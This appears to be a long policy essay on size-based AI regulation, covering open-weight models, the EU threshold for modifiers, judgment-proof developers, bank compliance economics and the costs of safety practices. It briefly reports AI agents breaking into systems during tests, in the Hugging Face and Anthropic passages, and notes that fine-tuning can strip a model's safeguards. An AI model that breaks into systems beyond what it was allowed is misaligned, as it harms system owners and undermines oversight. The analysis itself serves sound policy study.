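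But the reply works only if the law reaches the developers that release the most capable open models. Most of the leading open-model developers in 2026 are Chinese. A company that only publishes weights needs no office or customers in California, so a state attorney general may have nothing to fine or seize, and copies already downloaded would remain. Foreign developers may take precautions without being forced to, and Z.ai's part in writing the risk framework is some evidence of that, but the framework is voluntary. American policy also has a gap, since the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models and apparently no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

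Many of these developers would have few obligations even if they were in California. Epoch estimates that leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 took about 4.0 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. All of these estimates are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the American threshold is at least 17 times the largest. The largest estimate is for Kimi K2.5, which nevertheless scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute, though it calls that figure speculative. A good score on a general index isn't proof of a dangerous capability, and newer open models may have crossed the EU threshold.

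The revenue threshold creates a similar gap. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from most of the people who use them, so an influential open model can come from a firm with very low revenue. Some developers find ways to charge. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. But a start-up that crossed the compute threshold and then published its model for free would have only the few duties that the state laws give small frontier developers, even though nobody could reverse the release. If the law is to rely on the original developer, it should exempt small developers from fewer duties when they publish weights.

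The reply is weakest for alterations that add a capability the original developer never put there. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, is a small example. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, but in a later experiment, fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. A fine-tuner can also connect a model to new tools or have it make many attempts at a problem, which may add capability without further training. The original developer can test the effects of some of these changes before release, as OpenAI did, but it can't test the model with tools that don't exist yet.

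Even a developer that publishes nothing can lose control of a capability, because other firms can copy much of it cheaply through distillation, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's closed model Fable. If the accusation is true, a rule about releasing weights would not have stopped the copying, and Anthropic would have had to notice and block it.

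Regulators can also intervene on the platforms where people run models. Fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, but Ansari argues that controls on these platforms can persist. Because the largest open models need so much hardware, many users will rent it from a cloud company, which could check who its customers are. These checks wouldn't affect smaller models that people run at home.

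Stricter rules on release would also reduce the benefits of open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web, and researchers and small firms use open models for work they couldn't otherwise afford. Those benefits are a reason to limit the duties to the few releases that make a new dangerous capability available to everyone. A worst-case test before release would identify those releases better than the developer's revenue does.

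### The European rule for modifiers

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that trained the original. A firm below that threshold can use and adapt the model without taking on a provider's duties.

For gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train by Epoch's estimate, the threshold is a third of that, or about 1.6 × 10^24. Few small firms will get near it. O'Brien and colleagues used 1/1,800 of the original computation for fine-tuning, so they would have needed about 600 times as much to cross the threshold for their own models. Because the threshold is a fraction of the original computation, it rises with the size of the original. A firm that alters a model trained with 10^26 operations can use up to 3.3 × 10^25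 of its own, more than three times the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model has systemic risk.

The rule makes sense on grounds of proportionality. Most fine-tuning is harmless, as when a company teaches a model its product names, and requiring every such firm to document a model it didn't build would be wasteful. A firm that does a third as much training as the original developer has done a large part of the work and can probably afford the paperwork. The American state laws are more lenient, since they don't cover firms that only build on other developers' models.

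But the rule measures how much work the modifier did, which is a bad guide to how dangerous the result is. Lowering the fraction wouldn't solve this. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia and on dangerous biology using the same settings, so any compute threshold low enough to cover the biology run would also cover the Wikipedia run, along with a great deal of ordinary business use.

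A rule against publishing models with their safeguards deliberately removed would separate the two better, and it could apply to firms and individuals of any size, as a ban on sexual deepfakes can. It would be hard to enforce against uploaders who are anonymous or abroad. Hosting sites could take down the most popular of these models, but people who already had copies could still share them elsewhere.

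## Why a small developer may take less care than a large one

A small firm with a dangerous model may also have less reason than a large firm to be careful with it. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent that harm, but no firm can pay more than it has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it couldn't pay in full for the harm it might do.

### How a firm's assets limit its care

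Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 loses the same $30,000 whether an accident costs $30,000 or $100,000.

Suppose an AI developer could spend $5 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents $10 million in expected harm, twice what it costs. A developer with several billion dollars would have to pay the full damages, so the precaution is worth $10 million to it and it goes ahead. A developer with $20 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth 1% of $20 million, or $0.2 million, and it doesn't bother. In general, a developer with assets A will spend c to lower the chance of a harm L from p₀ to p₁ only if

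(p₀ − p₁) × min(A, L) > c.

Here that means having at least $500 million in assets. A poor firm may also take on work it shouldn't. If a model earns the small developer $3 million a year, the developer will run it without the precaution because its own expected loss is $0.4 million, even though the expected loss to everyone is $20 million.

The type of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. With a negligence rule, the precaution therefore removes the developer's whole 2% risk of having to pay, so the assets it needs before the precaution is worthwhile fall to $250 million, which is still far more than $20 million.

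*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses an objection by the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on care would have gone to its victims anyway, so care effectively costs the firm less than its price. In the example, the small developer still has a 1% chance of bankruptcy after taking the $5 million precaution, so this effect lowers the precaution's cost by only $50,000. The effect could be large where accidents are common, but it hardly matters for rare disasters.

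The judgment-proof problem is an argument against lighter rules for small firms. The threat of damages deters these firms least, so a law that also exempts them from direct duties removes another reason to take care. Small frontier developers in California and New York face no civil penalty for missing reports, and they may also be too poor for damages to deter them.

Whether a firm is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes, depends on its assets relative to the harm it could do. A bakery with $200,000 in assets isn't judgment-proof if the most harm it could do is $50,000 worth of food poisoning. But a small AI developer with a powerful downloaded model could do far more harm than it could pay for.

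### Making small firms take more care

One remedy is to require a minimum level of capital. Bank capital rules work partly this way, since owners with more of their own money in a bank have more to lose. A minimum of $500 million would make the developer in the example take the precaution. But Shavell objects that such rules exclude firms that could pay for the expected harm, though not for the worst case. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would keep out firms that have less but would willingly pay the $100,000.

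Compulsory insurance avoids some of this problem. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, so spending $5 million on the precaution would save the developer $10 million. The developer wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because 98% of the cover is for losses it would never have to bear. Even the lower premium might put it out of business, but that is the right outcome if its model isn't worth the remaining $10 million of expected harm.

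Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it can't, the premium doesn't depend on care, and a fully insured developer takes less care than an uninsured one that could lose its own $20 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) repeats this warning and the one about excluding firms with few assets.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers, modelled on the scheme for nuclear power. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which explains why ordinary policies are inadequate. They almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and even the best-insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover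 in total.

Regulators can also require the precaution. A fine can work on a small firm where damages don't, because the regulator can impose it before any harm occurs. If an inspector has a 50% chance of catching a developer that skipped the precaution, and the fine is $12 million, skipping it costs $6 million on average. The developer can afford the fine, so it has a reason to comply. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. Shavell therefore also considers holding parent companies liable and imposing criminal penalties on people who wouldn't be careful if they could lose only their assets.

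### When hazardous work moves to small firms

If small firms can escape liability, a large firm has a reason to hand its dangerous work to one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in American industry, focusing on hazards that cause disease years after exposure. By then, a small company may have closed and left nobody to sue. They linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that divesting hazardous work to avoid liability may be a significant problem.

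The appearance of new small firms in risky industries is only indirect evidence, because they may appear for reasons other than liability, and counting them doesn't measure how careful they are. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* examines pollution itself, using differences in liability rules for toxic waste between states and over time. Strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe, once the estimates allowed for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt it. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown, which casts doubt on the reported wave of new firms.

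The best evidence comes from Texas, where a 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums based on a driller's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that after the law took effect, small drillers' environmental outcomes improved substantially and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. This is what Shavell's theory predicts if small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to limit their losses. But insurers would find a new AI developer harder to judge than a driller, because drilling is an old industry and the developer has little record.

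### Which AI harms would bankrupt a developer

How much a developer's size matters depends on the size of the harm. The table shows what share of each of three hypothetical harms developers with different assets could pay for. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, so the last column is the closest match for them.

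| Harm | Developer with $20 million | Developer with $5 billion | Developer with $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.0002% | 0.05% | 5% |

All three developers can pay for the small harm but not for the catastrophe. Their incentives differ most clearly for the harm in between, where the two larger developers have the full incentive to take care and the smallest has almost none.

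Size still matters somewhat for catastrophes. Lowering the chance of the $10 trillion harm by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to the richest developer, so it would take any precaution that does this for less than $5 billion. But it would refuse one that costs $20 billion, even though the expected benefit to society is $100 billion. For precautions that expensive, the largest developer needs direct rules as much as the smallest does.

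Balance-sheet assets also understate what some start-ups can lose. If a start-up has $20 million in the bank but investors value it at $2 billion, its owners could lose far more than the cash, so they may behave much like the owners of a richer firm. By contrast, a start-up that is about to run out of money has almost nothing to lose.

Liability can also be weak long before a firm runs out of money. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes companies that sell AI legal help as often young and short of funds, with terms of service that limit what customers can claim. Many of their customers use AI because they can't afford a lawyer, so they would struggle to sue. If one flaw cost a thousand customers $50,000 each, the total would be $50 million. A mid-sized harm like this can happen without a frontier model.

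### Reputation and competition

A large developer has a brand to protect, whereas an anonymous fine-tuner can start again under another name. But reputation is most effective at encouraging care when the people harmed are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. If a model breaks into a stranger's systems during a test, the developer's customers may lose nothing and have no reason to leave. Trout's review of the economic research also finds that reputation becomes less effective as competition increases.

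Trout had expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main reason frontier developers take too little care, but came to think that the race for market share matters more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is a guess about the heads of two very large start-ups, so it is weak evidence about a firm of ten people. Trout also cites reports of rushed safety tests, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. These suggest that the industry takes too little care, but not that large developers take less care than small ones. A smaller start-up may feel even more pressure if falling behind would mean losing its funding.

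### What comparisons of developers show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most complete recent comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall score and grade | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
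|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | No | No |

The scores don't follow size closely. Anthropic and OpenAI did better than Google, Meta and Alibaba, which are much larger companies. In early 2025 investors valued xAI at about $80 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, yet xAI failed and Anthropic came first. Mistral, which investors valued at around $6 billion at the time, did come last.

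Rankings have also changed faster than size could explain. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst possible grades in the index's previous edition, published in December 2025. By July 2026, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. All three companies still failed on existential safety, the part of the index about controlling future systems.

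The index offers some support for the idea that competition weakens care among the leading developers. The four companies with the highest scores, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes voluntary safety commitments as eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Companies with no safety framework had less to retreat from, so the retreat by the top four doesn't prove that competition affects the others less.

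The grades partly measure openness. The institute relied mostly on public documents, couldn't check companies' claims independently, and admits that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places, and answering was one of the indicators. A large company can more easily spare staff to write reports and fill in questionnaires, which could raise its grade without making its models safer. The institute also couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

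The law may also explain some of the differences. The institute notes that several companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A size-based law that makes large developers publish more will make them look more careful than small ones, even if they would have been no more careful without it.

The index can't be used to test Shavell's prediction, because the institute chose companies mainly for having had some of the most capable models. Even Mistral was valued at $6 billion, 300 times the assets of the small developer in the example. A better test would compare what firms of very different sizes did to keep their adapted versions of the same open-weight model safe.

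## Economies of scale in bank compliance

The judgment-proof problem is a reason to ask more of small firms, but they also pay more for compliance per dollar of business, which is the main reason to ask less of them. That cost per dollar is F/s + v, where F is the fixed cost of compliance, s is the bank's size, measured here by its annual running costs, and v is the further compliance cost per dollar of running costs. Suppose F is $110,000 and v is 2.7 cents. A bank with running costs of $2 million then spends $164,000 on compliance, or 8.2% of its running costs. A bank with running costs of $20 million spends $650,000, or 3.25%, and one with $200 million spends $5.5 million, or 2.8%.

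As size increases, the share falls steeply and then levels off just above 2.7%. Growing from $2 million to $20 million lowers the share by about 5 percentage points, while growing from $20 million to $200 million lowers it by only half a point. If real banks follow this pattern, relief from fixed costs matters a great deal to tiny banks and very little to medium-sized ones.

### What banks say they spend

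In the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), Dahl, Meyer and Neely compared compliance costs at real banks. They used a survey by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, which asked banks how many dollars they spent on compliance in 2014. For each of 469 commercial banks with less than $10 billion in assets, they divided the compliance cost by noninterest expenses, which are roughly the bank's running costs.

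| Bank's assets | Banks | Average compliance cost | Share of noninterest expenses | Banks with the top management rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 113 | $163,800 | 8.7% | 19% |
| $100–250 million | 154 | $268,500 | 5.9% | 29% |
| $250–500 million | 121 | $483,600 | 5.3% | 35% |
| $500 million–1 billion | 45 | $764,200 | 4.2% | 33% |
| $1–10 billion | 36 | $1,843,500 | 2.9% | 44% |

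The values of F and v in the example roughly fit the smallest and largest groups in this table. The three groups in between spent about 15% to 35% more than the formula predicts, so a fixed cost plus a constant rate is too simple a description. A closer one is that each doubling in size raised a bank's compliance cost by about 60%. These are rough calculations from group averages, but on either description compliance costs grow more slowly than the bank does.

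Staff made up more than 60% of compliance spending in every group. Their cost was 5.3% of expenses at the smallest banks and 1.8% at the largest. Legal fees were 0.1% or 0.2% of expenses whatever the bank's size, so they showed almost no economies of scale.

To check whether large banks spend less because they comply less well, the St. Louis Fed economists looked at the confidential ratings that supervisors give each bank's management. Larger banks were more likely to have the top rating, but the test is imperfect because the rating covers risk management in general as well as obeying the law. Among the smallest banks, those with the top rating spent less on compliance (6.8% of expenses) than the others (9.1%), so some of the burden on small banks may come from poor management or from fixing problems that supervisors have found.

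A follow-up study used three years of data from the same survey, covering more than 1,000 banks. According to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, compliance accounted for nearly 10% of noninterest expenses at banks with under $100 million in assets and just over 5% at banks with $1–10 billion. The smallest banks' share was about double the largest banks', down from triple in 2014. The later figure is probably more reliable, because the 2014 figure for the largest group came from only 36 banks.

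The most recent evidence, covering 2015 to 2024, comes from *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025), which compares the smallest quarter of survey respondents with the largest quarter. The smallest banks attributed 11% to 15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance, depending on the year, and the largest 5.6% to 9.6%. The gap was widest for consultants, where compliance accounted for 49% to 64% of spending at the smallest banks and 19% to 30% at the largest. Compliance also accounted for a larger share of data processing and accounting costs at the smallest banks every year. The difference in legal costs was statistically significant in only one of the ten years.

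*Too Small to Scale*, by Siems (the chief economist of CSBS) and Ross, concludes that compliance costs behave more like a fixed overhead than a variable cost. The data support a weaker claim, because a good part of the cost grows with the bank. In 2015 every bank in the largest quarter had at least 3.6 times the assets of any bank in the smallest quarter. If compliance were a pure fixed cost and payroll grew in line with assets, compliance's share of personnel costs at the largest banks should have been less than 28% of its share at the smallest. The actual ratio was never below about 40%.

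### What these surveys leave out

All these figures are banks' own estimates. Siems and Ross acknowledge that one banker may count as compliance what another counts as ordinary operations. Only about 10% of banks answer the survey each year, and those with the strongest complaints may be the most likely to reply. The St. Louis Fed economists pointed out that small banks that want lighter rules also have a reason to exaggerate.

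The surveys cover only spending on staff, data processing, lawyers, accountants and consultants. They leave out the profit banks lost on loans that rules stopped them from making, the cost of holding extra capital, and the banks that never opened because the rules made it too expensive. They may also include spending that has little to do with regulation, since a sensible bank would audit its accounts even if no law required it.

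### What one more employee does to a small bank

Whether spending 8.7% of running costs on compliance is a serious problem depends on how much profit the bank makes. In *Quantifying the Costs of Additional Regulation on Community Banks* (2013), Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt simulated the effect of new rules on about 5,400 American banks with less than $1 billion in assets. They assumed that the rules would force each bank to hire more staff, at $70,000 a year in rural areas and $90,000 in cities, and subtracted the cost from the bank's 2012 profit.

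One more employee at $80,000 a year costs a bank with $35 million in assets 0.23% of its assets annually, which was also the cost to the typical bank with under $50 million in assets. This matters because banks earn only a small return on each dollar of assets, and the smallest banks were already the least profitable. Adding half an employee raised the share of these smallest banks that were unprofitable by 6 percentage points, and adding two raised it by 33 points. In a scenario where they added about 10% to their staff and larger banks added proportionally fewer, 13% of the smallest banks became unprofitable, compared with roughly 2% or less in each group of larger banks.

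The result doesn't depend entirely on that assumption. When Feldman and colleagues assumed instead that larger banks would hire disproportionately more people, the smallest banks were still among the most likely to lose money, because they had so little profit to begin with.

A rule intended to make banks safer could make the smallest ones more likely to fail. Feldman and colleagues put the lower profits into a Federal Reserve model that estimates the probability that a bank will fail or nearly run out of capital within two years. That probability rose by at least one percentage point at more than half of the smallest banks, and by more than five points at over 30% of them. At almost all larger banks, it rose by less than one point.

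The simulation shows why a cost of $80,000, which a large bank would hardly notice, can decide whether a very small one survives. It doesn't measure the cost of any actual rule, because the number of extra employees is an assumption. It also somewhat overstates the damage by ignoring the tax a bank saves when its profit falls, and it leaves out the benefits of regulation, such as greater public confidence in banks.

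### An economy-wide estimate that disagrees

Research on American firms in general finds that the compliance burden doesn't simply fall with size. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated costs from the tasks people do at work instead of asking firms. They identified 829 of 19,636 task descriptions as involving compliance with regulation, and used these to estimate how much of each occupation's time goes on compliance. They then applied the estimates to government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

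By the most conservative measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. This share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. At its peak, it was about 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest. Financial firms showed the same pattern.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the fall above 500 employees to fixed costs. Larger firms assign compliance to specialists, who can do it more efficiently but are too expensive for small firms. The rise below 500 employees seems to come from the law, because many rules exempt small firms or have weaker requirements for them. The researchers also considered whether small firms do less because inspectors are less likely to visit, but found no evidence that this mattered much.

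The cost per unit, F/s + v, falls with size only if every firm faces the same rules. If a firm takes on new duties as it grows, F increases and the cost per unit can rise. A low burden at small firms may therefore be the result of size-based exemptions, so it doesn't show that these firms could comply cheaply without them.

The conflict with the bank surveys remains, because they find that costs per dollar fall steadily across banks that probably range from a couple of dozen employees to well over a thousand. One possible explanation is that the financial sector includes many small firms, such as insurance agencies, that aren't banks and have far fewer rules to follow. A bank with $50 million in assets still takes insured deposits and has to meet most of the obligations that come with them. Another possible explanation is that small banks exaggerate their costs.

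A third possibility is that the wage data miss part of the cost. They leave out what firms pay to outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, and the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. Leaving out outside advice probably makes little difference to the comparison, because legal, accounting and consulting costs made up 22% of compliance spending at the smallest banks in the St. Louis Fed's sample and 25% at the largest. Setup costs might matter more, since they fall hardest on new firms, and most new firms are small.

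### Banks that stop growing at the line

A bank's behavior can show what a rule costs it, even if its survey answers are unreliable. Suppose stricter rules apply above $10 billion in assets, and a bank that would otherwise grow to $10.6 billion stops just below the threshold. If it earns 1% a year on its assets, it gives up about $6 million a year, so it must expect the stricter rules to cost more than that. If a similar bank that would otherwise grow to $11 billion goes ahead, it must expect the rules to cost less than the $10 million a year it would have given up by stopping. The expected cost is then between $6 million and $10 million a year.

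Alvero, Ando and Xiao (*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, 2023) used this logic to estimate the cost of the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened American bank regulation after the financial crisis. They looked for an unusually large number of banks just below the law's size thresholds, including the one at $10 billion, and modelled how expensive the rules must be to produce that pattern. The costs were substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates. Columbia Business School, where Xiao is a professor, suggests that banks use high estimates to argue for deregulation.

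This is a good reason to distrust the level of self-reported costs, but it is weaker evidence against the pattern in the surveys. The behavior of a bank near a threshold shows only the extra cost of the rules above the line, including any income they would take away. It doesn't show the cost of the rules that apply to banks of every size, which are the ones a bank with $50 million in assets must follow. If banks of all sizes exaggerated by the same proportion, the smallest would still have the highest cost per dollar.

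Thresholds can also encourage mergers. If the extra rules cost a bank $8 million a year, that is 0.08% of assets at a bank with $10.1 billion but 0.04% at one with $20 billion. A bank that decides to cross the threshold therefore has a reason to grow well past it, and buying a competitor is the quickest way. Far below that threshold, small banks may decide to sell because of compliance costs. Banking Exchange reports that in one year of the CSBS survey, 85% of bankers said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy or merge.

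That doesn't show how many of the mergers would have happened anyway. The number of commercial banks in the United States fell from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024, according to Siems, but the number of community banks had been falling for decades before Dodd–Frank. Siems and Ross call regulation a significant contributor but accept that their data can't establish cause.

### When high costs justify simpler rules

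A rule's cost per dollar of business affects which banks can compete, but to decide whether the rule is worth having, a regulator should compare its total cost at a bank with the harm it prevents there. Suppose a rule costs every bank $100,000 a year and lowers each bank's chance of failing that year by one in a thousand. At a small bank whose failure would cost outsiders $20 million, the rule prevents $20,000 of expected harm, so it isn't worth having. If the failure would cost outsiders $1 billion, the rule prevents $1 million of expected harm, ten times its cost, even if the bank is so small that $100,000 is 5% of its running costs.

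A high unit cost therefore justifies a simpler rule, but it justifies a weaker one only if the bank would also do less harm. Most small banks probably would, though not because their unit costs are higher. Small banks are also not obviously less likely to fail. In Siems's data, the smallest banks had more capital than the largest in every year but also more overdue loans.

Some people also argue for sparing small banks to protect access to credit. Siems and Ross worry that losing them would make credit harder to get in rural areas, and the smallest banks in the survey lend far more to farmers, relative to their capital, than the largest do. Restoy was unconvinced by the broader argument that small banks make credit easier to get. He knew of no compelling evidence that credit is harder to get in countries where a few banks dominate, such as France, Canada and the Netherlands, than in Germany,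 which has many small banks.

Restoy set two conditions for lighter rules. They must not reduce a bank's capacity to absorb losses or survive a sudden shortage of cash, and they must not protect small banks from competition or give them an artificial reason to stay small. Many exemptions could meet the first condition, such as exemptions from filing reports that supervisors don't need. The Bank of England thought that small European banks were probably reporting more information than supervisors needed.

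The condition about competition is harder to meet, because any sharp line gives banks a reason to stop short of it. Restoy warned about this, and banks do gather just below $10 billion. The Bank of England also cautioned against "cliff effects" that hold back growth. The problem is probably worse where a country sorts banks into categories and changes many rules at a single line. Separate criteria for each rule create smaller steps, though Restoy noted that they are less simple and transparent. Criteria other than size can also help. For example, a rule against relying too heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets could exempt banks that don't borrow that way.

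The American option to skip the risk-weighted calculation in exchange for a high leverage ratio preserves protection, but it is worthwhile mainly for banks that already have the capital. Suppose it required a bank with $100 million in assets to raise its capital by 2% of assets, and capital cost five percentage points a year more than deposits. The bank would pay an extra $100,000 a year, which is a lot compared with the $160,000 to $270,000 that banks of about that size spent on all their compliance in 2014. But the smallest quarter of banks in Siems's data had average leverage ratios of about 12% to 13%, so many of them could probably have met a higher requirement at no cost. For those banks, the option adds no protection today, although it stops them from running down their capital later.

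Making a simple rule stricter as a precaution can also push small banks toward riskier lending. When the Bank of England wrote, large British banks could use their own models to set the risk weights on safer mortgages, typically at 3% to 15%. Banks that used the simple standard method had to apply 35%. If a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a £200,000 mortgage requires £5,600 of capital at a weight of 35% but £1,600 at a weight of 10%. The gap was smaller for riskier mortgages, so small banks had a reason to compete for those instead.

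Even so, the exchange is possible in banking because capital absorbs losses from almost any source. A regulator can let a bank skip a complicated risk calculation and require more capital instead, without knowing exactly which loans will go bad.

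## Economies of scale in AI safety practices

An AI developer has no close equivalent of bank capital, because no reserve would make up for skipping a test of whether its model can help someone build a weapon. It has to carry out particular safety practices, and whether a large developer can do so more cheaply than a small one depends on what determines the cost of each practice.

A developer's yearly spending on safety practices is F + nM + vu, where F is a fixed cost that is about the same for every firm, M is the cost for each of the year's n new models, and v is the cost for each of u units of use. A developer with more customers can spread F and M over them, but it still pays v for each unit of use.

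| Practice | When the developer pays | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Once, then for updates and reports | How much the developer promises |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Once to build them, then for each model | Number of risks and of new models |
| Adversarial testing | For each model, and after changes | Skill of the attackers to guard against |
| Protection of weights | All the time, per firm | Value of the weights to a thief |
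| Monitoring of use | Once to build the system, then with use | Number of users |
| Incident reporting | A little per firm, then for each incident | Amount of activity to search |
| Outside audit | Yearly per firm, and after releases | Depth of the audit |

### What drives the cost of each practice

Most of the cost of a written safety framework is per firm rather than per model. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for federal rules, would require each covered developer to explain how it evaluates four kinds of risk, name a responsible officer, certify its compliance every year and publish a risk report every six months. A developer with one model would write as many of these documents as a developer with ten, though its reports would be shorter.

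Following a safety framework can cost a developer far more than writing it, but the developer decides how much to promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, and that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A developer could save money by promising little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that existing frameworks vary substantially in scope and thresholds, so two developers with the same legal duty may have very different costs.

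Tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive to design because they need specialists, such as biologists who know which laboratory steps are hard. Running them can be cheap, though people still have to interpret the results. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost $1 to $85, so a thousand attempts with the most expensive model would cost about $85,000.

How often a developer pays for tests depends on what counts as a new model. *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, a forum post about draft European guidelines, warned that many duties apply per model, so releasing a "new" model might mean redoing everything. That gives developers a reason to call a new model an update. Under Anthropic's proposal, whatever the model was called, a developer would have to publish a new system card (a public report on a model's tests and risks) only if the model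 was materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

In adversarial testing, people try to get past a model's safeguards. More testing is always possible, because a more determined attacker may always find something the last tester missed. When OpenAI tested the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. A developer that wants to imitate such an attacker properly has to spend a similar amount. The cost depends on the model's capability and has little to do with the developer's revenue.

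Large developers probably have their biggest advantage in protecting model weights. Anthropic's proposed security duty covers the weights, the computers that train and run the model, and everyone with access to them, and it gets stricter as the consequences of a theft get more serious. A 50-person laboratory with a frontier model has to keep out the same foreign intelligence services as Google does, but Google already has a large security department. A developer that fine-tunes a public model has almost nothing to protect, because the original is free to download.

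Once a developer has built a detection system, the cost of monitoring grows in proportion to use. Suppose software flags one conversation in 100,000 for a person to review, and each review costs $5. A service with a billion conversations a year would pay $50,000 for reviews and one with ten million would pay $500, which is the same cost per conversation.

Incident reporting costs little until an incident occurs. The EU's code of practice then gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. A small firm may struggle to keep someone available who can meet the two-day deadline. Finding incidents can cost more than reporting them. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a developer with a thousand runs would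 have had much less to review.

An outside audit combines several of these costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends periodic in-depth reviews of a company's governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The in-depth reviews are a cost per firm, and the extra reviews are mostly a cost per model. An audit that checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, without judging whether the framework is good enough, should be cheaper. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers this kind of audit, and Illinois requires roughly the same thing.

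### Published estimates

Official figures for frontier developers are scarce. The EU's code of practice gives no cost estimate and says only that managing systemic risk (in the AI Act's sense) "merits significant investment of time and resources". *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that complying with the Act's rules for a "high-risk" system costs roughly $600,000 upfront plus $100,000 a year, or about $220,000 a year averaged over five years. But high-risk systems are mostly products for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, so the estimate is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay.

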